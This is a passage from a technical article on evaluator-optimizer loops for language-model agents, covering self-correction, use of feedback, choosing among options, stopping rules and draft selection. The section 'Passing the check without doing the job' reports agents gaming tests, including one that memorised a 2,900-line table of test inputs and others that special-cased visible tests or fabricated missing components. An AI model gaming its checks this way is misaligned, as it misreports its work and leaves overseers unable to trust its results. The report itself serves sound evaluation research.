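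Even with complete and correct feedback, the models met all the rules in 55.5% of tasks on average. Results varied widely, as this selection shows. The arrows run from the first draft to the end of the loop.

| Model | Exact length | Lexical | Compositional |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.2% → 99.6% | 71.9% → 99.8% | 96.5% → 100% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 7.3% → 99.0% | 52.9% → 98.8% | 98.5% → 99.2% |
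| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6.7% → 96.2% | 51.3% → 82.3% | 96.9% → 99.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.8% → 70.1% | 44.8% → 54.8% | 77.1% → 97.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.5% → 79.4% | 33.3% → 50.8% | 71.3% → 97.3% |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.8% → 30.0% | 24.6% → 40.2% | 75.0% → 97.9% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.2% → 1.5% | 22.7% → 24.2% | 26.0% → 26.5% |

With exact feedback, the two strongest models went from hardly ever hitting the word count to nearly always hitting it, while Qwen3 1.7B gained almost nothing. Size alone doesn't explain the differences, since Llama 3.1 8B beat Qwen3 32B, a model four times its size, by 49 points on length.

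Better first drafts don't explain them either. When four models started from the same drafts, all written by Llama 3.1 8B, Llama succeeded on 76.2% of length tasks, compared with 33.8% for Gemma 2 9B, 17.1% for Qwen3 14B and 12.9% for GLM-4 9B.

Jiang and colleagues then kept the text fixed and varied only the number of words to add or remove. Qwen3 32B tended to remove too many words and add too few. For Qwen3 30B-A3B, the median change in length was zero for every request they tried between cutting ten words and adding twenty.

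In 79% to 90% of failed runs, depending on the family, the model repeated an earlier draft word for word. Deleting the old drafts from the prompt at that point made Llama 3.1 8B and GLM-4 9B much more likely to write something new, but their success rates on the length tasks where they had got stuck rose only to 21.7% and 8.3%. The researchers also continued 144 failed runs to as many as 32 revisions, and only 12 succeeded.

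The result shows that a loop with a perfect evaluator can still fail because the generator doesn't make the required changes. However, an exact word count is an unusual requirement, and the checker didn't measure quality, so a passing draft could read badly.

### Noticing, describing and acting on an error

To repair an answer, a system has to notice an error, describe it, and correct it. In the exact-feedback study, a program did the first two, so the failures occurred when the model did not use the feedback to correct its answer. In self-critique, the model has to do all three.

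Models differ greatly in how often they notice their own errors. Li found that GPT-3.5 detected 82% of its errors and a Claude model only 10%. Whether a model corrects an error also depends on whose error it appears to be. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) placed identical errors either in the user's message or in the model's own answer. The 14 models tested, none of them reasoning models, often corrected an error in the user's message but missed the same error in their own answer. The paper calls this a "blind spot" and puts it at 64.5%. This is a reason to present a draft to an evaluator as someone else's work.

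The best evidence on describing errors comes from *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025), which collected 1,000 problems in 11 fields, including law, math and the humanities. Each problem had a checklist of about ten requirements, and an answer passed only if GPT-4.1 judged that it met them all. The models then revised their answers four times with different amounts of help.

| Help given | Llama 3.1 70B | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
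|---|---|---|
| First answer | 4.7% | 29.5% |
| Revised without help | 4.6% | 31.3% |
| Revised with the whole checklist | 48.2% | 75.8% |
| Revised with the requirements it had missed | 69.7% | 94.7% |

Both models could make most of the necessary changes but couldn't work out what to change. With the checklist, they still had to find the requirements they had missed, and telling them which ones these were added another 19 to 22 points. When the feedback included only half of the checklist, the models fixed the faults it covered and had trouble with the rest.

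Lee and colleagues conclude that finding what to fix is the main bottleneck. But the checklists may make this bottleneck look larger than it is. The researchers produced most of them from reference answers, so a requirement can give away part of the answer.

Cupiał, Pobłocki and colleagues (2026), in *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?*, measured how much written feedback helps a model that has already been told its answer is wrong. Thirteen open-weight models took turns as student and teacher. A program checked each answer, and the student retried after each wrong one, up to ten attempts in total. The table gives the average share of problems solved.

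| Task | No feedback | Student's own feedback | Feedback from its best teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad math | 43.9% | 48.6% | 60.5% |
| Competitive programming | 52.8% | 57.0% | 68.7% |
| Language puzzles | 12.0% | 12.6% | 21.6% |
| Grid puzzles | 18.2% | 26.9% | 33.2% |

A model's own feedback usually helped little more than simply trying again. The largest difference, 8.7 points on grid puzzles, may come partly from outside information, because the model writing the feedback also received a program's report on the failed attempt. The figures in the last column are somewhat inflated because the researchers picked each student's best teacher after seeing the results.

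The choice of student explained 77% to 97% of the variation in gains, and the choice of teacher explained 1% to 12%. In 29% to 41% of comparisons, students did better with the teacher that solved fewer problems itself. A developer choosing models for a loop should therefore test them together, and test the generator on its use of feedback as well as its first answers. It is still unclear why some models use feedback badly. *Feedback Friction* (2025) ruled out the model's confidence, its familiarity with the data and the complexity of the reasoning as explanations.

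External feedback can also go unused if the evaluator doesn't receive it. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, planted errors in good answers, such as changing a command to delete inactive users into one to delete all users. Gemini 3 Flash fixed 86.3% of the errors when asked to improve the answer, and 95.6% when it also received a simulated user's comment.

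In 205 cases, Gemini fixed the error only when it was given the comment. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, then compared the two versions without seeing the comment and preferred the corrected one 54.6% of the time. With comments from real conversations, it preferred the corrected version 34% of the time, though the labels for which version had fixed the problem agreed poorly with human judgement in that setting. An evaluator like this could reject a repair because it lacks the information that made the repair possible.

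### Passing the check without doing the job

Tests cover only part of what a developer wants, and repeated feedback from them pushes the generator towards that part. *SpecBench* measures this gap on 30 programming tasks, from a parser for a common data format to an operating-system kernel. Agents could run visible tests of each feature while they worked. Hidden tests then checked whether the features worked together, as the written specification required. For a database, the visible tests might cover joining tables and grouping rows separately, while a hidden test used both in one query.

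All the agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but Claude Code's pass rate was 43 to 48 percentage points lower on the hidden tests than on the visible ones. The gap was larger for weaker models and for longer programs, and the worst gaps grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in program length. Further revision didn't reliably close the gaps.

*SpecBench* counts the whole gap as reward hacking, although an honest failure to make the features work together would look the same. Reward hacking is clearer in some cases, such as that of an agent that had to write a compiler and produced a 2,900-line table of memorised test inputs.

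It is often hard to tell a real fix from one written only to pass the tests. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) describes an agent repairing a date library that noted the settings and expected results in the visible tests, then wrote a special branch for those settings. The branch might be correct, but the tests can't show that it works for other users. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) describes another workaround, in which agents setting up software sometimes made substitutes for missing components. Telling them not to do this made it less common but didn't stop it.

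A developer can keep some tests out of the loop and run them only on the final draft. If their results enter the generator's prompt, the generator can fit its code to these tests too, and they stop being useful.

Many tasks have no checker. Chen and colleagues cite a study of literary translation, with nine models and seven language pairs, in which revision mainly improved fluency, style and terminology, while faithfulness to the original improved less and less consistently. A program can check that a translation uses the agreed spelling of a character's name, but judging whether it keeps the author's irony still takes a reader who knows both languages.

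## When an agent must choose between given options

Many decisions require an agent to choose between given options. It may have to pick one of five flights or decide whether a refund request meets a shop's policy. Criticism can't improve these options the way it can improve a draft, so an evaluator's objections help only if they lead the agent to a better option or stop it from taking a bad one.

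An evaluator can judge each option against a standard, such as "arrives before noon and costs under $400", which may leave several acceptable options or none. It can instead compare the options with each other and name the best, but then it always picks one, even if all of them are bad.

### Five options, one acceptable

Suppose that exactly one of five flights is acceptable. An evaluator judges each flight separately, wrongly rejecting 40% of acceptable options and wrongly accepting 5% of unacceptable ones. It rejects everything if it turns down the acceptable flight and all four of the others:

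```
0.40 × 0.95^4 = 0.33
```

So the agent ends up with no flight about a third of the time, although a good one was available. Suppose a developer adds two more evaluators for safety and requires all three to agree. If the evaluators' mistakes are independent, the acceptable flight passes only 0.6³, or 21.6%, of the time, and the agent ends up with no flight about 78% of the time.

| Approvals required | Only the acceptable flight passes | It passes along with a bad one | Only bad flights pass | Nothing passes |
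|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of one | 49% | 11% | 7% | 33% |
| Two of three | 63% | 2% | 1% | 34% |
| Three of three | 22% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 78% |

The two-of-three rule leaves the agent with nothing about as often as a single evaluator does, but it lets through far fewer bad flights.

Now suppose the program must return a flight. It picks at random among the accepted flights or, if there are none, among all five. With one evaluator, it returns the acceptable flight 61% of the time and a bad one 39% of the time. If it were allowed to return no flight, it would return the acceptable one 54% of the time, a bad one 13% and none 33%. Forcing a choice adds 7 points of right answers and 26 points of wrong ones. Comparing the flights should work better than picking at random, because one rejected flight may come much closer to the standard than another, and an accept-or-reject verdict doesn't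 record that difference.

When none of the five flights is acceptable, a comparison always picks a bad one, while the single evaluator approves one only 23% of the time. If all five are rejected, that is therefore some evidence that none is acceptable, but the evidence is weak if the panel is very strict. If half of all sets contain one acceptable flight, five rejections by the single evaluator lower the chance that the set contains one from 50% to 30%, while five rejections by the unanimous panel lower it only to 44%.

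### Why multiple-choice tests flatter self-correction

As the CommonSenseQA results showed, a model that learns its answer to a multiple-choice question is wrong can simply try another option. If there are m options and a program guesses at random among those it hasn't tried, its accuracy after r rounds is

```
accuracy = A + (1 − A) × r / (m − 1)
```

where A is the accuracy of the first answers. With five options, four rounds always reach 100%. With two options, a single "wrong" gives away the answer.

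In Huang and colleagues' experiment on CommonSenseQA, GPT-3.5 did slightly better than this kind of guessing, but GPT-4 did worse. GPT-4's score rose from 82% to 85.5% after two rounds, with the answer key used to decide when to stop, whereas guessing would have raised it to 91%. Without that baseline, the gain would look like successful self-correction. GPT-4 presumably kept some of its wrong answers or returned to them.

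An agent's harness can create the same situation by reporting that an option has failed and asking for another. This works well if the evaluator is reliable. But if the evaluator wrongly rejects the only acceptable flight, every remaining option is bad, and the agent can recover only if the harness lets it reconsider a rejected one. A generator that writes drafts doesn't have this problem because it can always produce another correct draft.

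When models have no answer key, multiple-choice questions don't necessarily make self-correction look more effective. In *Self-Correcting Large Language Models*, Rahmani, Krishna and colleagues (2025) tested six models, ranging from SmolLM2 1.7B to Gemini 2.0 Flash, on the same questions with and without answer options. Some questions asked whom a pronoun referred to, and others invited common misconceptions. The models reviewed their answers for up to five rounds.

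With options, the models rarely changed their answers, right or wrong, so accuracy rose slowly. Without options, accuracy rose quickly in the first round or two, then levelled off or fell as the models began to replace correct answers. GPT-3.5's sharp drop in accuracy on CommonSenseQA shows that a fixed set of options doesn't guarantee stability. In that test, the model was prompted to find problems with its answer, while Rahmani and colleagues asked for a review. This difference in prompts may explain much of the difference in results.

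### When models change their answers

An agent that receives an objection to a choice it has made must decide how much weight to give the objection. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, measured this mainly with Gemma 3 12B, a small open-weight model from Google. The model answered 2,000 questions about which of two latitudes was a given town's. A second prompt then gave it advice from another model and let it answer again.

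The researchers varied three things in the second prompt. It either showed Gemma's first answer or replaced it with "xx". The adviser's answer agreed with Gemma's, disagreed with it or was blanked out. The adviser's stated accuracy ranged from 50% to 100%. The adviser was not real, so the researchers could test every question in all 36 combinations. They measured Gemma's confidence from the probabilities it assigned to the two options.

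Gemma changed its answer 13.1% of the time when it could see its first choice and 32.5% when it couldn't. When the adviser disagreed, it changed its answer 39.2% of the time with its first choice visible and 85.0% with it hidden. When Gemma could see its first choice and received no advice, it never changed its answer, and its confidence rose although it had no new information.

When researchers asked Gemma which of two numbers was even and replaced its first answer with the wrong one, it changed that answer 74.5% of the time, so it wasn't simply copying the visible answer. The effect also depended on whose answer the prompt said it was. When the prompt attributed the first answer to a different model, Gemma changed it about equally often whether it was visible (33.2%) or hidden (31.3%).

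Gemma also gave far too much weight to disagreement. With two options, an ideal reasoner switches only if the adviser's accuracy is higher than its own confidence. This table compares that rule with Gemma's behavior when its first answer was hidden.

| Adviser's stated accuracy | Confidence needed to keep the first answer: ideal reasoner | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 77% |
| 60% | 60% | 92% |
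| 70% | 70% | 96% |

An adviser that is right half the time on a two-option question is no better than a coin toss. Yet when such an adviser disagreed with Gemma's first answer, Gemma usually switched unless it was at least 77% confident in that answer.

On average, disagreement lowered Gemma's confidence 2.6 times as much as Bayes' rule (the standard formula for updating a probability) requires, while agreement raised it only 1.1 times as much as it should. Suppose a model is 80% confident and an adviser with 70% accuracy disagrees. The model's confidence should fall to 63%, so it should keep its answer. If its confidence falls 2.6 times as far, it drops to about 36% and the model switches.

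GPT-4o showed both biases. OpenAI's o1-preview also favored its visible first answer, but the researchers couldn't measure how it weighed advice because they had no access to the necessary probabilities. All of these models are now old. The adviser also gave an answer without an argument, whereas an evaluator in a loop normally explains its objection.

The two biases have opposite effects, so removing one can make the other worse. Hiding a model's first choice stops the model from favoring it but makes the model more likely to follow bad advice. Zhuang et al. (2025), in *LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators*, also found that agents favored options they had already chosen. This bias was stronger when the agents appeared to control the choice, varied greatly with the prompt's wording, and may be weaker in larger models.

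Newer models can still give up correct answers when challenged. Saadat and Nemzer (2026), in *Certainty robustness*, gave four models 200 math and reasoning questions, then replied either "Are you sure?" or "You are wrong!" whether or not the answer was right. The numbers in brackets are counts of correct answers that became wrong and wrong answers that became correct.

| Model | Correct at first | After "Are you sure?" | After "You are wrong!" |
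|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 169 | 174 (2 broken, 7 repaired) | 166 (14 broken, 11 repaired) |
| GPT-5.2 | 133 | 67 (72 broken, 6 repaired) | 114 (30 broken, 11 repaired) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 131 | 132 (9 broken, 10 repaired) | 49 (93 broken, 11 repaired) |
| Llama 4 Scout | 73 | 79 (12 repaired, 6 broken) | 77 (18 repaired, 14 broken) |

GPT-5.2 abandoned more than half of its correct answers when asked if it was sure, but fewer than a quarter when told it was wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.5 held steady when asked if it was sure, but abandoned 71% of its correct answers when told it was wrong. A developer therefore can't predict from one phrasing how a model will react to another. When asked for a confidence rating, both models rated correct answers higher than wrong ones overall, but still abandoned many correct answers.

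These replies contained no information about the question. In *Not One Belief* (2026), such empty challenges also turned correct answers into wrong ones without correcting wrong answers. Asking the question again didn't correct wrong answers either. Training a model to resist all disagreement is a poor remedy, because some objections are right. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) distinguishes pressure, such as "I don't think that's right", from evidence, such as a relevant reference note. It warns that training a model to resist pressure can make it less responsive to evidence.

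One way to help an agent tell them apart is to have it record its reasons before it sees the objection. In *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (2026), the agent records its claims, its confidence in each and the checks that support them before reading the user's reply. If the objection doesn't challenge any of those checks, the agent has little reason to switch.

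### A final check on customer-service agents

The simplest choice is between releasing a result and withholding it. Zhang, Xu and Chen (2026), in *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?*, tested an evaluator that made this choice after simulated customer-service agents finished their work. The agents, built on six models, handled 16 retail tasks such as returns, exchanges and order changes. A hidden program then checked whether each task was done correctly.

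The evaluator was the same model as the agent. It read at most the last eight messages, cut to 300 characters each, and couldn't look at the shop's database. If its reply contained the word "INCOMPLETE", the system withheld the result and gave the agent no chance to repair its work.

| Actual outcome | Rejected | Total | Share rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 83 | 137 | 61% |
| Correct | 16 | 92 | 17% |

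*False passes*, cases that ended as complete although the outcome was wrong, fell from 58% of all cases without the evaluator to 21% with it. Nearly all of the drop came from the rejections themselves. The evaluator added less than a cent to the cost of each case.

The agents' underlying success rate was 38% without the evaluator and 40% with it. The evaluator can't have caused this small difference, because it ran after the work was finished and scored. It did make the released results more trustworthy.

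In another version of the system, the evaluator could send work back for repair. This version had a success rate of 36% and a false-pass rate of 57%, and it cost about twice as much as the plain agent. The versions didn't cover exactly the same cases, so the slight drop in success may be due to chance. Still, on these tasks a final accept-or-reject check achieved far more than evaluation with repair.

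In these retail cases, the final check stopped 83 wrong results and held back 16 correct ones. Ignoring its one-cent cost, the check is worth having unless holding back a correct result does more than about five times as much harm as releasing a wrong one. It is therefore a good fit before telling customers that a disputed payment has been resolved, if staff can promptly review the withheld cases.

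The check is less useful when the agent is usually right. If 95% of results were correct and the evaluator's error rates stayed the same, the evaluator would stop about 30 of the 50 wrong results in 1,000 cases, but it would also hold back about 165 of the 950 correct ones. The check would then be worthwhile only if a false pass did more than about 5.5 times as much harm as a needless delay. A shop answering routine questions about opening hours would do better without it.

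Zhang and colleagues put dollar values on the retail results, comparing the evaluator with a written plan given to the agent before it started. For tasks that changed something, such as an order, the plan was worth slightly more when a false pass cost $2 ($1.97 per case, against $1.53 for the evaluator). When a false pass cost $200, the evaluator was worth much more ($97 against $35). But they assigned no cost to holding back a correct result, so their calculation favors the evaluator wherever delays are expensive.

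The error rates also changed with the task. In a small test on airline bookings, the evaluator again rejected 61% of wrong outcomes, but it also rejected 7 of 17 correct ones, or 41%. The second figure is very uncertain because it is based on so few cases, but it suggests that an evaluator's error rates on one task may not apply to another.

A rejection at the end also can't undo what the agent has already done. If the agent refunded the wrong order, withholding its closing message doesn't reverse the refund, and running the agent again might issue a second one. For actions like these, the harness should run the evaluator before the action and require approval for the specific refund or cancellation.

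### Choosing between goals that conflict

Sometimes no option meets every requirement, and the agent must decide which requirement to sacrifice. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave single agents and teams of agents such a task. The agents had to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases while keeping the average cost to $1,000 per patient.

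Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95% of them meant treating at least 27 patients. Even if every treated patient had sepsis, the average cost would be $1,445 per patient. An evaluator that applied both the detection and cost standards would therefore reject every possible program. The agents had to decide how many missed patients to accept in order to limit overspending.

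Each team had a manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. The manager divided the work into eight parts. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agents' programs. The gap was 36 points with Claude Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but only about 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6.

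The researchers then added an evaluator-optimizer loop, in which a programmer had to revise each part until a reviewer approved it. They tried separate reviewers, programmers reviewing one another, and the manager reviewing everyone, first with ordinary instructions and then with instructions to consider the safety of the whole system. None of these arrangements reliably closed the gap.

Two measures together brought the teams back to about the single agents' level on the sepsis task. One programmer was responsible for the safety of the finished program and could change any file, and the manager wrote a safety specification before dividing the work. These measures also worked best on a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, though with Opus 4.6 they only partly closed the gap.

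The researchers attribute the problem largely to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. The teams were less likely than single agents to run the whole program on real data, notice that it missed patients and try to fix it. Across the five models, the single agents' programs caught 24 percentage points more of the sepsis cases. The difference shrank to 4 points after the researchers accounted statistically for those three behaviors. The evidence was weaker on the news task, and the analysis relied on another model to label the behaviors from transcripts.

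All the models came from Anthropic. The study also treats the single agent's choice as the right one, though a hospital with a fixed budget might disagree. Still, the result shows a limit of reviewing work in pieces, since eight parts can each pass review without anyone having approved the trade-off in the finished program.

### When to offer "none of these"

A set of options may contain nothing acceptable, and models don't always detect this. In *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, Kim and Jung (2026) removed the correct answer from each of 1,118 ten-option math questions. The models could pick one of the nine remaining options or reply "ABSTAIN". The prompt told them to abstain if no option was valid, and that a correct answer scored 4 points, an invalid one minus 1, and abstaining zero.

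To separate this skill from mathematical ability, the researchers looked at questions that each model had always answered correctly when the right option was present. When that option was missing, GPT-5 chose an invalid one 10.2% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 19.4% and GPT-4.1-nano 45.5%. GPT-5-mini did so 12.8% of the time in math and 42.2% on a smaller set of questions from many subjects.

The wording of the instruction mattered more than the penalty for a wrong choice. Gemini 3.0 Flash's rate of invalid choices rose from 9.1% to 31.2% when the prompt gave the scoring but didn't mention that every option might be wrong. Changing the penalty had almost no effect. With a half-point penalty, a guess is worthwhile if it has more than an 11% chance of being right, and a two-point penalty raises that threshold to 33%. Yet GPT-5-mini chose invalid options 13.1% of the time with the half-point penalty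 and 13.2% with the two-point penalty. The models may have ignored the penalty or assigned such high confidence to their wrong choices that it made no difference.

Adding "none of the above" as an option can also lower accuracy. *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2026) tested models that answer questions about images. InternVL2.5-8B's accuracy at identifying birds fell from 61.4% to 55.7% when "none of the above" was added to four options that included the right answer.

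So "none of these" needs a price, and the harness can apply that price itself instead of relying on the model to weigh it. Let p be the chance that the best available option is acceptable, V the value of choosing an acceptable option, L the loss from choosing a bad one and C the cost of choosing nothing. The agent should choose an option only if

```
p > (L − C) / (V + L)
```

Suppose a suitable flight is worth $100 to a traveler, an unsuitable one loses $300, and asking the traveler to decide costs $10 worth of time. The agent should book only if it has at least a 72.5% chance of being right. If seats are selling out and waiting would cost $200, the threshold falls to 25%.

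In the five-flight example with a single evaluator, if the evaluator accepts only one flight, that flight is the right one about 88% of the time, and the agent should book it whether or not there is time to ask the traveler. If the evaluator accepts two flights, each has about a 47% chance of being right, so the agent should ask the traveler if there is time and book one of them if there isn't. If it rejects all five, each has only a 20% chance, and the agent should book none of them, even in a hurry.

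These percentages assume that one of the five flights is acceptable. If all five may be bad, each flight's chance is lower and the case for offering "none of these" is stronger. If the options cover every possibility, as when an agent must approve or refuse a request by a deadline, "none of these" has no meaning, and the harness should instead specify which answer applies when the evaluator is unsure. C can also exceed L. For example, a warehouse robot blocking a corridor may do more harm by waiting than by taking the slower of two routes. It should then take the route that looks better, however unsure the evaluator is.

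The harness should record a deliberate "none of these" separately from a crash or an unreadable verdict. Confusing the two spoiled the proof search described earlier. If the evaluator rejected all five flights, it makes sense to search for more or ask the traveler to relax a condition. If the evaluator failed, it makes sense to run it again on the same five.

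## When to stop, and which draft to return

An evaluator-optimizer loop needs a way to end when no draft passes. Anthropic's March 2026 guide warns of expensive loops in which the evaluator keeps finding minor issues and the generator keeps fixing them, long after quality has levelled off. Anthropic advises developers to set a maximum number of rounds and a quality threshold before the loop starts.

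In *ASTRA*, Javaji, Trabelsi and colleagues (2026) ran a loop with a limited number of rounds on 987 real fault tickets from telecom networks. A judge model scored each troubleshooting report on five criteria, and if the scores were low, the system went back to the logs, manuals and old tickets for more evidence. The finished reports averaged 4.94 out of 5 for clarity, but only 59.9% identified the right fault area, so a report could finish the loop and still be wrong.

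### Limits on rounds and spending

A fixed limit on rounds is easy to check and guarantees that the loop ends. Developers can choose the limit by measuring how quality changes with each round. *ATLAS* (2026) describes a system that translates compiled programs back into a form that compilers use internally. The share of translations that ran correctly rose from 56.9% without feedback to 94.5% after five rounds, but only to 95.0% after seven, so the developers set the limit at five.

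The weakness of a fixed limit is that easy and hard tasks get the same number of rounds. The best number also depends on the kind of work. *Another Turn, Better Output?* (2025) reports that late rounds still helped in math, but for coding it recommends stopping or starting over if a correct program doesn't appear quickly.

A budget limits the cost directly, which is useful because some rounds cost more than others. Anthropic's Agent SDK lets developers cap the number of turns or the dollars spent. Neither cap is set automatically, though Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* calls a budget a good default for agents in production. However, a budget can end the loop just after a revision has made a good draft worse.

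The money for extra rounds may also be better spent on a stronger generator. In *GameAnything* (2026), coding agents built playable games and then refined them. Qwen3.8-Flash scored 50.0 after three rounds, at $1.90 per game, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 51.4 on its first attempt, at $0.26. After three rounds, DeepSeek scored 59.1 for $1.72, about the same score as Claude Sonnet 5.5 without refinement (59.2 for $1.84).

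### Score thresholds

A score threshold lets easy tasks finish early. Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu (2026), in *Optimal Stopping of Self-Refining Foundation Models*, worked out where to set it. Let β be the value of a perfect score in dollars and c the cost of a round. If the harness keeps the best draft so far, another round is worth running when

```
β × (expected rise in the best score) > c
```

If the expected rise gets smaller as the score gets higher, there is one score above which another round costs more than it is likely to gain. Hammar and colleagues prove that this threshold is the same in every round. A round with Claude Haiku 4.5 cost them about one cent. If a perfect score is worth $1, the loop should continue only while the expected gain exceeds 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 0.1 if a perfect score is worth 10 cents.

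They estimated the expected gains from ten rounds on 50 programming tasks, using Haiku 4.5, Gemini Flash-Lite 3.1 and GPT Codex Mini 5.1. Most of the improvement came in the first three or four rounds, while the cost grew steadily. On 50 other tasks, the threshold gave a better balance of quality and cost than any fixed number of rounds from one to six, for every model and value of β they tried.

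The scores in that experiment came from running the code and measuring its speed and memory use. If a model assigns the scores, the loop ends as soon as the model overrates a draft enough to pass the threshold. The loop also needs a limit on rounds, because it would never end if the generator couldn't reach the threshold.

### Stopping when scores stop rising

A harness can also stop when the score has not improved for a set number of rounds. This rule needs no target score, but it requires an evaluation every round and can end a loop just before a large gain. In *GameAnything*, Qwen3.8-Flash gained 0.8 points in the first round of building games and DeepSeek gained 1.1, neither distinguishable from chance. After three rounds, their total gains were 14.8 and 7.6 points. A rule that stopped after one round without a clear gain would have missed nearly all of those gains. These results also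 contradict Hammar and colleagues' assumption that gains shrink as scores rise.

A loop is less likely to stop too early if it requires two signs of stagnation, because either one alone could come from random variation in the models' output. *AstroReview* (2025), a system that reviews and revises proposals for telescope time, stops when the new draft is nearly identical to the last one and the score has changed by less than one point. Otherwise, it stops after three rounds.

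A model can also decide when to stop. In *TUMIX* (2025), several agents with different tools answer a question, read one another's answers and try again. After at least two rounds, a model decides whether to stop. This gave nearly the same performance for 49% of the cost. Stopping when the majority answer had stayed the same for two rounds did worse. The model could base its decision on how much the agents agreed, but an evaluator in an ordinary loop can't, because it has only one draft to read.

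### Stopping when drafts stop changing in meaning

If the generator is only rewording its answer, a harness can detect that without asking a model for a score. Shrivastava (2026) tested this in *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops*. A small program turned each draft into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured the distance between consecutive drafts, which is near zero when they mean the same thing. The loop stopped when the distance stayed below 0.06 for two revisions in a row, or after six drafts.

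One question was whether cypress and Ajuga are both genera. The answer grew from 16 words to 82, 110 and then 162, while the distance between consecutive drafts fell from 0.144 to 0.027 and then 0.007. The loop stopped at the fourth draft.

The main test used 60 questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from more than one passage. Llama 3.1 8B wrote, criticized and scored the answers. Shrivastava generated six drafts for each question and applied every stopping rule to the same saved drafts, so chance differences in the drafts could not favor one rule. The quality score runs from 0 to 1 and averaged 0.670 for the sixth drafts.

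| Stopping rule | Average drafts | Tokens, compared with six drafts | Quality, compared with six drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little change in meaning, twice | 3.92 | −38% | −0.004 |
| Always three drafts | 3.0 | −53% | +0.001 |
| First draft only | 1.0 | −86% | +0.030 |
| Critic approves | 6.0 | 0% | 0 |
| Several signals, with a judge scoring every draft | 2.40 | +129% | −0.004 |
| Highest-scoring draft, chosen afterwards | 2.73 | +170% | +0.115 |

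Stopping when the drafts' meaning stopped changing saved 38% of the tokens with no detectable loss of quality, although the scores were too noisy to rule out a small one. Simply limiting the number of drafts to three saved more tokens and did just as well. Returning the first draft used the fewest tokens and had the highest average score of any rule a developer could use in practice, though its lead could be chance. Shrivastava points out that HotpotQA answers are short and often need only one draft, so revision had little room to help in this test.

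The critic's approval never ended the loop early, which is the problem Anthropic warns about. The loop that scored every draft stopped soonest, but the scoring more than doubled the cost.

Longer text can settle quickly too. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?*, had GPT-5.5 revise 50 machine-learning abstracts ten times each. They counted an abstract as settled when two revisions in a row changed less than 2% of the text and altered its length by less than 3%. Every abstract settled, on average after one to three revisions. This loop had no evaluator, and a critic that raises a new objection each time could keep the text changing for longer.

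A draft that has stopped changing may still be wrong. In Jiang and colleagues' study of exact feedback, most failed runs eventually repeated an earlier draft word for word. The loop should stop then, but the harness should not report success. Comparing embeddings can also miss small changes that matter, such as a corrected digit or an added "not". For numbers and code, a harness should compare the answers or test results instead.

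### Keeping the best draft

When a loop reaches its limit, an earlier draft may be better than the latest one, as Rajasekaran found when choosing among Anthropic's web designs. In *Write, Execute, Refine* (2026), a model revised the written instructions that an agent used for its tasks. Two revisions raised the agent's average success rate from 67.3% to 76.6%, and a third lowered it to 75.3%. The scores imply about 150 tasks, so the drop is about two tasks and may be chance, but there is no reason to prefer the third revision. Saving every draft takes little storage and lets the harness return the second revision.

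Choosing the best draft is easy when the tests are reliable. Wahi's system keeps a change to an agent's instructions only if the measured pass rate doesn't fall, and restores the last good version if repair attempts fail.

Choosing which draft to return is harder when the evaluator is a model. If it overlooks a fault, it will overrate drafts with that fault, and picking the highest score will tend to select them. Wahi argues that a loop optimizes towards its evaluator's errors instead of averaging them out. Later drafts are riskier because the generator wrote them in response to that evaluator's objections.

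The last row of Shrivastava's table shows the same difficulty. Picking the highest-scoring draft for each question raised the average by 0.115, but the experiment used the same scores to pick the drafts and to measure the gain. If all six drafts were equally good and each score varied at random with a standard deviation of 0.09, picking the highest would still raise the average by about that much. Some drafts probably were better than others, but the experiment can't show how much better.

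An evaluator can seem accurate overall and still be poor at choosing between answers to the same request. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026), GPT-5 scored four answers to each of 5,000 chatbot prompts. Its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores, which many developers would accept. But picking the answer it scored highest gave only 21% of the improvement that a perfect choice would have made over a random one.

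Much of the correlation came from prompts on which all four answers were good or all were bad. Among answers to the same prompt, the correlation was only 0.27. GPT-5 also used only about 20 different scores, so two-thirds of the pairs were tied. Asking it to compare two answers directly raised the share of the possible improvement achieved from 21% to 61% on 7,000 pairs. But some of those pairs included a deliberately bad answer, and the benefit was less consistent with four candidates.

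Drafts from one loop are often very similar, so ties are likely. *3DCodeVerse* (2026), which builds 3D scenes as code, ranks the drafts from all rounds by score. If the top two are within 0.03, a model can compare them directly, once in each order. The second-ranked draft replaces the first only if it wins both times, which guards against bias toward whichever draft comes first.

A developer can reduce shared errors further by using a different model for this comparison and not showing it the earlier reviews. The candidates should include the last draft. In Wu and colleagues' test, Gemini 3.5 Flash compared the original, first revision and tenth revision of each of ten abstracts, and chose the tenth revision every time.

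### What to do at the limit

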